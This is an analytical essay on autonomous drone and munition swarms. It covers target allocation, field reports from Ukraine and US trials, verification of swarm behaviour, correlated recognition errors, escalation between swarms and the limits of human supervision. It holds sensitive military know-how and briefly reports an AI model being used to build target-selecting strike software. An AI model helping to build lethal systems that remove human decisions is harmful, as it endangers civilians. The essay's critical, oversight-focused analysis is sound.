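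The operator thus chose the target, the number of munitions to use on it and even the points of impact. Choosing the number alone involved considerable judgement, as the formula from the previous section shows. If each drone has a 0.5 probability of destroying the tank and the attempts are independent, the fifth drone adds about 3% of the tank's value to the expected damage. Allocation software using that formula would have sent it to any other target worth more than a sixteenth as much. By marking five points on one tank, the operator made that decision instead of the software. An officer may have good reasons to do so, for instance if the tank must be destroyed.

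With Pasika, a system from Sine Engineering in Lviv, drones plan their own paths to an area the operator has set and circle there while keeping in touch by radio. They strike when the operator tells them to attack targets that the operator has identified. An operator in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by the call sign Samosud, told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones. His account carries some weight because he uses the system rather than sells it, but he is only one user and the article gives no figures. His explanation is plausible because the drones are already overhead when the assault begins. Most of that advantage would remain if a person assigned every drone to its target.

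Swarmer's software goes further. In its first reported success, in September 2025, a single operator used a scout drone to find a target, and two bombers then attacked it automatically. It isn't clear from the public account whether the second bomber waited for the result of the first one's attack. If it did, the software also assessed the damage, and this was the smallest version of the shoot-look-shoot problem. Otherwise, the software had little to do beyond flying two aircraft to one place without a collision.

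### Finding a target without a group

Finding a target and sharing out targets are separate abilities, and the Swedish ALMA test involved only the first. BAE Systems Bofors supplied a loitering munition, and Scaleout Systems, a Swedish start-up, supplied the recognition software. At BAE's Winter Demo 2026, the munition searched an area for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and required no communication with the ground. People had set the parameters for attacking an armoured engineering vehicle beforehand, and a pilot stood by to intervene, but nobody selected that particular vehicle.

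The Maryland drones flew as a group but didn't pick targets, while the Swedish munition picked its own target but flew alone. The two abilities depend on different equipment, so progress in one doesn't bring the other. Recognition takes a camera, a trained network and a processor, while coordination takes a rule and usually a radio. Ten munitions with only the Swedish software, launched together over the same road, might well all rank the same vehicle highest and attack it, as the three munitions in the earlier example did when their links failed. Drones with only a coordination rule would circle until someone gave them targets.

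Recognition appears more clearly in recent combat reports, though again in single drones. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis, a small Ukrainian drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it. Taking control could mean only steering to a target the pilot has chosen, but the drone's maker, The Fourth Law, describes software that can also choose targets.

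A Russian drone may have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*, citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators concluded the drone had chosen its final target itself. It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to image recognition, and had no radio antenna, so no pilot could have redirected it by radio and it could not have exchanged radio messages with other drones. The finding comes from one side in the war, but it rests on physical remains. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the recognition software in the wreckage was unencrypted and that investigators could read the code specifying what the drone should look for. A strike doesn't always destroy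 the evidence on board, but software alone, without a log, can't show what the camera saw in the final seconds.

Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says that Russia now attacks Zaporizhzhia with such Molniyas and Kyiv with longer-range, AI-equipped Geran drones. He adds that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

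American trials produced a similar error. In June 2026, Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for autonomous drone swarms with 27 selected companies, held a round in which drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some drones proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups, which were also parked outside the designated area of operations. Human commanders rejected the targets. A Pentagon official thought the software had proposed them because it had been trained to spot white Toyota Hilux pickups in the desert.

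Real systems have made errors like the misidentified truck in the earlier example, and in this case a commander had to confirm the target before the drone could strike. The official called this arrangement "on the loop", but a commander whose confirmation the drone needs is in the loop. The official spoke to Bloomberg anonymously and did not name the companies, but the story deserves more trust than most in this field because it embarrasses the programme that the official helps to run. The official also said that the Pentagon had not yet found a company that could do everything required.

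### What the war adds

Histories of swarm warfare often begin with Israel's 2021 operation in Gaza. The Straits Times calls it the first use of a combat drone swarm and says that the drones tracked down Hamas groups firing rockets, but that it is unclear how they communicated. Since drones can track targets without attacking them, the Gaza drones may, on this evidence, have divided up the search while people chose the targets and attacked them by other means. If so, the operation is no precedent for munitions that allocate their own strikes.

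Meier says that drones with Auterion's technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that software helped to identify the target in hundreds of them. A representative of the Ukrainian armed forces told Bloomberg that he could not comment. Even if the figures are right, they are for drones flying singly, not in swarms. After the Florida test, Auterion expected Nemyx to enter combat in Ukraine within months, and The Straits Times suggested that it might already be in use. Yet the August article described Auterion's drones in Ukraine as operating autonomously but one at a time.

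More recent Ukrainian reports show one person handling several aircraft. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns an entire raid to a single operator to save manpower. Five bombers would be more aircraft than in Swarmer's reported success. But the ratio of pilots to aircraft doesn't establish whether a person or a machine divides the targets, since one pilot could assign each bomber's target by hand or send all five to the same building.

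The clearest official account of group control at the front concerns cargo delivery. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map and the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly there without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control in the final minutes of the mission. The ministry says that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. Although the ministry has an interest in advertising the technology, it claims only modest autonomy. The machines fly most of the route and a person controls the end, which in an attack would include the strike.

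Neither a large number of drones nor a radio network linking them shows by itself that the drones arranged their own attack. On 13 March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, reaching targets 20 kilometres deep. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. That is possible, but Operation Spider's Web showed that a large attack doesn't need a swarm. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reports that Russia uses mesh networks inside its drones for precision strikes on Kyiv. A mesh network can carry bids in an auction between munitions, but it can also carry video to a distant pilot and steering commands back.

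### What the next systems are meant to do

LUCAS, an American counterpart to Iran's Shahed, is a long-range drone that destroys itself on impact and costs about 35,000 dollars. American forces first used it in combat against Iran in 2026, launching it in large numbers. The Pentagon's research office has since chosen Shield AI to install Hivemind so that the drones can coordinate their movements and adapt to changing conditions. The project is due to end with a demonstration in which one operator controls a lead drone and the others follow. Because following a leader only involves movement, the demonstration could succeed completely without any drone choosing a target or dividing targets with the others.

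Shield AI says it has sent hundreds of its AI pilots for attack drones to Ukraine. Brandon Tseng, an executive at the company, claims that ten in ten drones now hit their targets, up from one in ten. HuffPost Greece reports neither the number of attacks behind this claim nor confirmation from a user, and a perfect hit rate is doubtful in a war with so much jamming and air defence. The rate also measures only how well each drone hits, and a group can divide its targets badly even if every munition hits.

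The same article describes BlitzBox, a container from the American firm DZYNE Technologies that can launch up to 100 cheap drones in a wave. The drones mainly use satellite navigation to reach preset coordinates, and when used this way, 100 of them leave less to the machines than two Swarmer bombers do.

Some developers want software to pick targets as well as coordinate the group. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a September 2026 report by the American AI company Anthropic that Russian developers had used its model Claude to create software for an autonomous swarm of strike drones. According to Mediafax's *Dezvoltatorii ruși au folosit inteligența artificială pentru a construi software pentru drone*, the developers programmed the swarm to choose its own targets and crash into them without a human making the final decision, and repeatedly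 used a location in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the target. This is good evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish that the swarm ever flew.

The Pentagon, meanwhile, is working on the orders that such groups receive. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, had announced the competition for this software on 13 January, with prizes of up to 100 million dollars and successive elimination rounds (DIU, 2026). Its release supports the outline of the project but can't confirm the progress, which was claimed ten months later. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous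 Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live, but this information also comes from the department, which will publish results only when the competition ends.

The orchestrator would have machines turn a commander's intent into numbers, a job people have so far done before launch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who headed the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group when the competition opened, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of programming behaviours. If a munition swarm took orders this way, a commander might tell it to stop a column before it reaches a bridge, and software would have to work out how much each truck is worth, how long the swarm may wait and how many munitions to hold back. Donovan also insisted that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.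 The January release sets that as a goal but describes no method for showing a commander the numbers behind a plan.

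## Can a swarm's behaviour be predicted before launch?

Tests on a single munition can show how far it flies, how often it hits and how often it mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, but not how it responds when a neighbour misses, stops transmitting or sends false information. According to *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), engineers program each robot separately and often reach the group behaviour they want by trial and error. A team of robots therefore still needs to be tested together, even if every robot in it has passed its own tests.

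### More situations than anyone can test

Eight munitions have 28 links between pairs. If each link either works or fails, there are about 268 million possible patterns, compared with eight for three munitions. Each pattern can occur with any of the 1.7 million ways to assign eight munitions to six trucks, and with different hits, misses and losses. Many of these combinations are equivalent because the munitions are identical, and many others are harmless, but testers don't know beforehand which ones matter.

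*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula for this growth. If one robot can be in k situations, r robots can be in k^r joint situations, not counting the variables that describe the group as a whole. One of the paper's models has no targets, weapons or enemy. Each robot in it occupies one of 64 squares, faces one of four directions and has one of two states of motion, so k is 512. Three robots then have about 134 million joint situations, and four have about 69 billion.

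### What simulations and trials can establish

Simulation is the cheapest way to test a swarm in many situations, and it is good at estimating average outcomes. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), Clark, Mudrik and colleagues simulated a blue swarm trying to intercept a red swarm as it flew at a valuable target. Each drone could destroy enemies at a rate that depended on distance, and random draws determined which drones survived. They varied the size of the swarms and the range and rate of fire of their weapons.

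The average survival of the red drones followed a fairly simple formula, though the team says it would be hard to guess from the rules. There were also sharp break points between success and failure, near which losing a few drones could change the result of the engagement. In a separate simulation, in which a group searched an area, communication between the searchers changed how success varied with group size. Tests with working radios may therefore be a poor guide to how the same group behaves under jamming.

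These formulas describe the simulated drones, and Clark and colleagues say that checking the formulas against hardware is a separate research question. An officer also needs to know things that an average survival rate doesn't show, such as which munition attacked which vehicle and what was standing beside the vehicle.

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a University of Bristol study, compared simulations with real robots. Five robots collected movable platforms in a model cloakroom less than four metres square. No robot was allowed into a zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one was allowed into the buffer around it. Because breaking the buffer rule takes at least two robots, it could not be tested with one robot alone.

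The team ran 1,000 coarse simulations, ten detailed ones that included friction and collisions, and five trials with real robots. All three methods showed robots blocking the exit, so the simulations had found a real fault. They were less accurate about its size:

| Average time per 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| One robot in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |
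| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 s | 44 s |

The detailed simulation and the real robots used the same control code. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences between their results to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that build up during a run. The largest relative error, a factor of four, was in the measure that depended on several robots being in the same place. With only five real trials, that could be chance. The team considered it too expensive to run enough physical trials to find out, even though its robots survived every run, unlike munitions, which are destroyed in a live trial.

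### Proofs about small swarms

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out that simulations and field tests cover only particular instances of a swarm's behaviour. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to determine whether a rule holds in every case that a model allows. In model checking, a common form of formal verification, software explores every state the model can reach and either confirms the rule or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it.

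Antuña and colleagues checked a simple method for keeping robots within radio range of one another. A robot turns around if it loses contact and has too few neighbours left, and it turns in a random direction when it regains contact. The method was required to connect all the robots eventually. With three robots on a grid of 25 squares, the checker found a case in which they all keep moving south and one never rejoins the others. Random simulations could easily miss such a case.

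Detailed models are practical only for small swarms. Antuña and colleagues cut the time needed to check three robots on a 36-square grid from almost ten hours to seven minutes by treating arrangements with the same relative positions as one. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which models close to the robots' actual control software were feasible only for groups of fewer than four. More abstract models can handle larger swarms, for instance by counting how many robots are in each state instead of tracking each one. Checking such a model might establish that no more than two munitions ever attack the same vehicle, but not which two or where they came from.

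The Bristol team used a counting model and found that it broke the fire-exit rule too. But the team built the model from averaged simulation data, so any error in the simulations carried over into the proof. Any such proof depends on its model's assumptions. If the model assumes that the munitions recognise vehicles correctly, a checker could approve the software that sent munition 3 to the civilian truck in the earlier example.

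### Checks during flight

Engineers can also leave part of the checking until the swarm is in the air. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested a system that prevents collisions between drones. Each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and sends it to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones take avoiding action. The software therefore has to consider only the next four seconds from the drones' actual positions, instead of every flight that might have led there.

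The check took about half a second, mostly to send the boxes by radio. The team made 140 individual drone flights outdoors, including six flights by a swarm of eight, and reports that the swarm avoided all collisions. This is substantial evidence by the field's standards, since only 8% of the 330 swarm research papers the team surveyed included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% included one with more than three drones. But six flights is a small sample, and a swarm that had a collision on four flights out of ten would still have about a 5% chance of completing six without one.

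Other proposals are further from use. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) puts a safety monitor on separate hardware to enforce fixed limits on swarm software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The paper calculates that the rate of hazardous failures could stay below one per ten million hours if the monitor's coverage, roughly the share of dangerous faults it catches, exceeds 99.91%. The design has yet to be tested on representative hardware. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) notes that established monitors protect single machines, and proposes one that covers the obligations of a whole swarm. It has been evaluated only in simulation.

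A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can measure whether the munitions are following it. Position, time and the number of strikes are much easier to measure than whether a truck is civilian. A monitor that uses the same camera and recognition software as the munition will repeat its mistakes.

### Ten munitions and one mistake

Suppose ten munitions each meet the same kind of civilian vehicle, and each has a 0.05 probability of mistaking it for a military one. What the munitions have in common doesn't change the expected number of errors, which is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5 per attack, but it heavily affects the chance of many errors in one attack.

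If ten munitions each judge correctly 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.95^10, or about 0.6, so at least one errs in about 40% of attacks. The probability that all ten err is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten instead rely on one recognition model and one shared picture, they effectively make a single judgement, so all ten err together in 5% of attacks.

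Real swarms may well fall between these extremes. Suppose the munitions run the same software but use their own cameras, and low sun affects one mission in ten. Each munition's error rate is 0.41 in low sun and 0.01 otherwise, which again averages 0.05.

| | Independent errors | Low sun in one mission in ten | One model, one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors per attack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
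| At least one error | 40% | 19% | 5% |
| Three or more errors | 1.2% | 8.5% | 5% |
| All ten err | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 75,000 | 5% |

Testing the munitions one at a time, over a representative mix of conditions, would show the same 5% error rate in all three cases. Group trials can also mislead, because when ten munitions share one model and one picture, each trial produces ten results but tests the recognition only once. On average it would take 20 such trials to see the first error, compared with two or three if the errors were independent. A short series of trials could therefore make the swarm with the worst possible failure look like the safest.

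Whether errors are independent also determines whether it helps to require two munitions to agree before either attacks. If each has a 5% chance of misjudging the vehicle and their errors are independent, the chance that both misjudge it is 0.25%. If they share one model and one picture, the chance stays at 5%, because the second munition repeats the first one's judgement. Engineers could install different recognition software on different munitions, though models trained on the same photographs may still share weaknesses. Without the agreement rule, using different models would make errors smaller but more frequent, and the expected number of civilian vehicles attacked would remain 0.5.

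An enemy makes the 0.05 figure uncertain. Imani and Lan argue in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that safe group behaviour depends on the integrity of the information that members receive and pass on. An enemy who wants to deceive the swarm has a reason to create conditions that the testers left out, so an error rate measured on a test range may be too low for a battlefield. The enemy's effect on the number of shared errors is even harder to estimate, because testers would have to guess what the enemy will try.

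### Rating the risk of emergence

Swiss researchers have tried to include unexpected group behaviour in a practical risk assessment. Christen, Salvi and Burri worked on the underlying scheme with an international team, and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement and technology agency, funded it. Assessors rate a robot green, amber, red or grey on 29 criteria, or on 37 if its makers designed it to cause harm, and weight each criterion by its relevance. The question under "Emergent Properties" is "Can system-to-system interaction yield unexpected or emergent properties?"

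*The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (2021) reports that researchers from the University of St. Gallen applied the scheme to four robots at a rescue exercise in July 2020. The robots were an excavator, a quadcopter that searches for radioactive material, a drone that catches other drones with a net gun, and ANYmal, a four-legged robot for exploring underground. None was a munition swarm, but ANYmal came closest in one respect because it belonged to a team of walking and flying robots that merged their data into a common map.

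The assessors flagged emergent properties as a potential concern for ANYmal. They expected emergent behaviour from the team of robots and didn't consider it serious in a controlled competition, but thought it might be in a real rescue with lives at stake. They based this judgement on watching the robots and interviewing the leaders of the development teams. They therefore identified a question for the developers to answer, but didn't measure how often the robots would behave unexpectedly. According to the paper, the scheme also doesn't transfer easily to "systems of systems", a category that includes swarms.

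Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at St. Gallen, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* that single drones may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. If any munition can replace any other, for example, it is harder to say which one will destroy the radar, but more likely that one of them will. Trusilo concludes that critics and supporters of swarms can both be right, depending on whether they assess the individual drones or the whole swarm. The article offers no measurements, though the reasoning is sound. A swarm's reliability in completing its mission still doesn't establish how much risk it poses to people near a particular target, such as those in the civilian truck of the earlier example.

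### Promising surprise and control together

Military research programmes have reasons to promote the behaviour that makes swarms hard to test. Hälterlein shows that they promise swarms that organise themselves and adapt in unscripted ways, yet still follow a commander's intent. In 2016 the Pentagon released 103 small Perdix drones in a test and praised their collective decisions and their ability to rearrange themselves after losses. That year the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that it would be hard to know beforehand whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

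The programmes try to reconcile the two promises through indirect control. Engineers adjust the rules each robot follows, or the settings of those rules, and expect the group to stay within acceptable limits. Hälterlein describes the resulting dilemma as governing too little or too much. The swarm may act against the mission if it has too few restrictions, but too many remove the adaptability that was the reason for building it. Badly chosen restrictions may even cause the behaviour they were supposed to prevent.

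Hälterlein goes further and argues that neither human supervision nor programming in advance can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks. That is true, but the same could be said of most weapons, and it does not show how large the risk is. Some of the evidence is also indirect. The article cites Hälterlein's earlier work on models of epidemics to support the claim that one simulated scenario can produce drastically different results depending on a swarm's initial state.

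A swarm can surprise the enemy without surprising its own side to the same degree. Its owner can run its software thousands of times before launch, while the enemy doesn't have the software, target values or bounds. The owner can use this advantage by restricting the swarm to plays, which are group behaviours that engineers define and test in advance and that the swarm may use only under stated conditions. OFFSET, an American research programme for swarms of up to 250 robots, recorded tactics in a playbook of this kind and built them from simpler individual behaviours. Testers then have a finite list of plays to examine, although they still have to test switches between plays and the effect of losses during a play.

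### When two swarms meet

The owner's advantage shrinks when the other side has a swarm too, because neither side can test its software against the enemy's. Each swarm reacts to what the other does. Klare's *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* reports that in 2021 the American National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that "challenging and untested complexities of interaction" between such weapons could cause unintended escalation. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, also warns that malfunctions in AI systems can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states.

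Two swarms that follow simple rules can escalate in a way that testing each one alone does not reveal. Suppose that two hostile states each program their swarm to send two munitions for every one the other side sends. Each state tests its rule against a single intruder, and two munitions launch each time, as intended. Then one munition strays across the border. The other side sends two, the first side answers with four, and the next two responses are eight and sixteen. Counting the stray, 31 munitions are now in the air, although both swarms have followed their rules exactly and no officer on either side has ordered an attack of that size.

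There is little direct evidence for this danger. Klare cites no case in which two swarms have escalated a fight, and the commission used the word "untested". The simulations by Clark and colleagues offer some indirect support, since they include opposing swarms and sharp break points. But they measure who wins an engagement that has already begun, not whether a small incident grows into a larger conflict.

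Klare also suggests that a swarm's "group-mind" might override an instruction to return to base if it loses contact. Nothing about emergent behaviour makes that likely. Munitions that share out targets by auction have no procedure for deleting an order, although a software fault could cause them to ignore one. The same article raises a more plausible danger, that a swarm might attack communications facilities that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. This could happen without a group mind or a malfunction if the swarm is ordered to destroy communications sites in an area and nobody has excluded the shared facilities.

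Bounds and tested plays reduce both dangers. In the border example, if one side's bounds allow it to send only two munitions without a new order, the exchange stops at seven munitions instead of 31, and an officer has to decide what happens next. The limit works even though that side knows nothing about the enemy's software. Leaving the shared communications site out of the permitted area would protect it in the same way, as long as the munitions can determine their own position. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly notes that older autonomous systems were relatively predictable because they followed a known set of rules.

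However, knowing one side's rules doesn't make the whole exchange predictable. A limit of two munitions controls how many one side sends, but the enemy may mistake even those two for the start of a larger attack. The limit is also a military disadvantage, because a swarm that must wait for a new order may lose to one that doesn't. Commanders who expect to face such an opponent will be tempted to raise the limit, and the higher both sides set it, the larger the exchange can become before anyone has to approve the next step.

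## How much can one person supervise during an attack?

A limit that requires an officer to approve the next step only helps if the officer has time to decide. To supervise a strike, the officer has to notice that a munition has chosen a target, understand what the target is and what stands near it, decide whether the strike may go ahead, and send an order that reaches the munition before impact. An officer who recognises a civilian truck and decides to spare it still fails if jamming delays the order by ten seconds and the munition hits first.

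### Twenty strikes in a minute

Suppose a swarm makes 20 strikes within 60 seconds and a proper check of one strike takes 10 seconds. One supervisor can complete six checks in that time, leaving 14 strikes unchecked. Checking all 20 within the minute would take four supervisors, or one who needed only three seconds per check.

Even six checks is an optimistic estimate. Suppose the supervisor first sees the targets as the minute begins and a munition hits every three seconds. Three strikes land before the first check is finished, so the supervisor has to skip ahead to targets that will be hit later. If an abort order also takes five seconds to reach a munition and take effect, the sixth check ends too late to stop any strike, leaving five useful checks.

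The swarm could help by showing its targets earlier. To check them all in time, the supervisor would need the full list 140 seconds before the minute begins, assuming the same pace of strikes and ignoring the delay in sending orders. Loitering munitions may be able to circle for that long. But some early checks go out of date. The supervisor may establish that nobody is standing near a vehicle, and that may no longer be true two minutes later, as with the truck in the first section that drove on past a row of houses. Once the supervisor has established that a vehicle is military, that remains true whichever munition attacks it.

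The time a supervisor needs depends on the number of judgements rather than the number of munitions. When the operator in Maryland sent five drones at one tank, one look at the tank was enough to identify the target for all five. Twenty munitions aimed at four vehicles would need four such checks, which one supervisor could complete in 40 seconds. Supervision takes the most time when every munition has its own target, and spreading munitions over many targets is one of the main reasons for using a swarm.

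The default determines what happens to the unexamined strikes. If each strike needs approval, 14 munitions must wait or abort, and the attack loses most of its force. If the supervisor only has a veto, all 14 go ahead. Software could put the most doubtful targets at the top of the supervisor's list, which would make better use of six checks than picking at random. It wouldn't help with a civilian truck that the software has labelled as military with high confidence, because that truck would be near the bottom.

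### One commander and a hundred robots

Researchers have measured how directing a large group of robots affects one person, most notably in OFFSET, the swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's "swarm commanders" at the programme's final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

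The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and directed flying and ground robots through a mock town. Most orders were prepared tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software could pick suitable vehicles nearby to carry them out. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these into a workload score out of 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

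| Period | Workload scores | Share in overload | Longest overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 recorded shifts | 12,181 | 3.1% | 4 min 15 s |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors watching | 432 | 16.2% | 2 min 10 s |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 4.7% | 3 min 35 s |
| 17 November, midday shift, high wind | 1,250 | 6.1% | 4 min 15 s |
| 18 November, afternoon, two commanders (one measured) | 1,046 | 0% | None |

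The low overall figure is reassuring for a three-hour search of a town, but less so for a one-minute attack, which could fall entirely within one of these spells of overload. The visitors' period is the best guide to a high tempo, because the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles as possible moving, and even then most scores were below the threshold.

The longest overload came while the radio network was failing and had little to do with the size of the swarm. The team restarted the system during this period with just 30 simulated vehicles. The commander was creating orders that the system didn't carry out. An enemy with a jammer would try to cause the same problems during an attack.

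The scores are best treated as rough. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload using an average value from a model built for a different supervisory task. The scores therefore couldn't reflect peaks in visual load, although Adams and colleagues expected vision to be a main source of workload in this job. Stress, by contrast, probably inflated the scores by raising the commanders' heart rates. The "100" in the paper's title also includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the shift's total reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones.

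The task was mainly to steer a group. DARPA used printed tags to stand for hostile fighters, non-combatants and explosives, and a robot that read a tag looked up its meaning in a table, so the robots didn't have to tell a soldier from a farmer by appearance. The commander didn't have to judge whether a particular person or truck could lawfully be attacked. The trials show that a trained person can move about 100 robots around a town, but not that the same person could have judged ten strikes in a minute.

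One episode came closer to that kind of judgement. The allocation software had been assigning real and simulated aircraft interchangeably, so a commander had to select simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander described feeling "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to allocate vehicles. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says that the commanders denied ever feeling unable to continue. Both can be true, since people can work at their limit without stopping. But the commander's remark suggests that workload rises when each choice could hurt somebody and the person can't leave it to the software.

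Adams also says that a commander's workload rose while they were adjusting a play and fell once the order had gone out. Launching a prepared mission plan took one button press and barely changed the workload. This is a good argument for preparing plays in advance. It also means that low workload is weak evidence of good supervision, because pressing a button to approve 20 strikes is equally easy whether or not anyone has looked at the targets.

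Another OFFSET team's paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), asks whether a single operator can command more than 150 autonomous vehicles "in tactical maneuvers", which is again a question about movement. Recent papers treat the programme's results as a reason to change the human's job. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, notes that workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. It proposes that people set the mission's intent and constraints, handle exceptions and authorise actions, while the aircraft handle navigation and coordination. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) likewise expects the human role to move from control towards command.

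Handing navigation to the aircraft frees the time a supervisor would otherwise need for planning routes and avoiding collisions, but it doesn't shorten authorisation, which is the part of the job that the time budget limits. If a person must authorise each target separately, 20 targets still take 200 seconds.

### Noticing that something has changed

The first of the four steps, noticing, is the easiest to test in isolation. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. Each drone was red, blue, green or yellow, and one vanished partway through each clip. The volunteers had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two between clips. In the second,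 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24, and the number changed by up to 16.

When the swarm shrank slightly, people tended to report a higher workload than they did when it had been that size all along. When it grew slightly, they tended to report the same workload or a lower one. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. When the swarm grew or shrank by eight drones, the workload pattern disappeared, but people were less accurate after it grew and more accurate after it shrank.

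A munition swarm shrinks with every strike. If the result carries over, the supervisor will get less relief than one would expect from the falling numbers, at least while munitions drop out one or two at a time. However, the effects were modest, and the volunteers were members of the public, recruited online, who only had to watch. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most such monitoring, and that an operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The experiment didn't measure either of those activities or any judgement about force.

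Underground robot trials came closer to testing whether a person can check a machine's conclusions. In a DARPA competition that allowed each team one human supervisor, robots searched tunnels for objects and reported what they found. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that had planned for very little human involvement. At its first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location, so the team gave the supervisor more control. Workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, then fell after the team improved its tools. This is evidence that a supervisor can catch a machine's recognition errors, although a strike, unlike a report, can't be corrected afterward.

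People also need a sign that something is wrong. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) examined when people step in to help a single exploring robot. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. One experienced participant stepped in because the robot was navigating inefficiently, and some people gave it a fixed time to recover. None of these cues would expose the misidentified truck from the earlier example, because a munition flies just as smoothly toward the wrong vehicle as toward the right one.

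### When an order makes things worse

Even a supervisor who notices something odd may do better to wait. A swarm needs time to settle after an instruction, and sending another during that time can leave it performing worse than if the supervisor had done nothing. Researchers call the benefit of waiting neglect benevolence. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, suggests estimating this benefit from the time since the last intervention and from how well the swarm stays together and holds its direction. Those measures suit a moving flock, but a similar problem could arise when munitions divide targets among themselves.

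Suppose a munition misses truck 1 and the swarm starts a new auction. For a few seconds truck 4 has no attacker, so the supervisor moves munition 6 from truck 6 to truck 4. Meanwhile the auction, which hasn't yet registered the order, assigns munition 5 to truck 4 as well. Truck 4 now has two attackers and truck 6 has none. If the supervisor corrects that too, the swarm has to start again. If the swarm needs eight seconds to settle after each order, even a quick-thinking supervisor can give at most eight well-timed orders in a minute.

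When many vehicles launched at once, they often blocked one another, and the OFFSET commanders had learned to usually let them find their own way out. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander stepped in sooner to get the swarm moving, and the workload score went into overload within the first five minutes. Adams and colleagues don't compare how quickly the blockages cleared with and without intervention, so this shows the effect on the commander's workload but not on the swarm.

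Patience makes sense when the worst outcome is an inefficient allocation, but it's dangerous when a munition is about to hit a civilian truck. The supervisor also has to give the right kind of order. If the supervisor recalls munition 3 from the misidentified truck C in the earlier example but leaves C on the list, any other free munition still calculates an expected gain of 2 there and may take over the attack. The swarm would respond to the recall as it would to the loss of a drone. To save the truck, the supervisor has to remove C from the list, and every munition has to receive that change.

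### Agreeing with the machine

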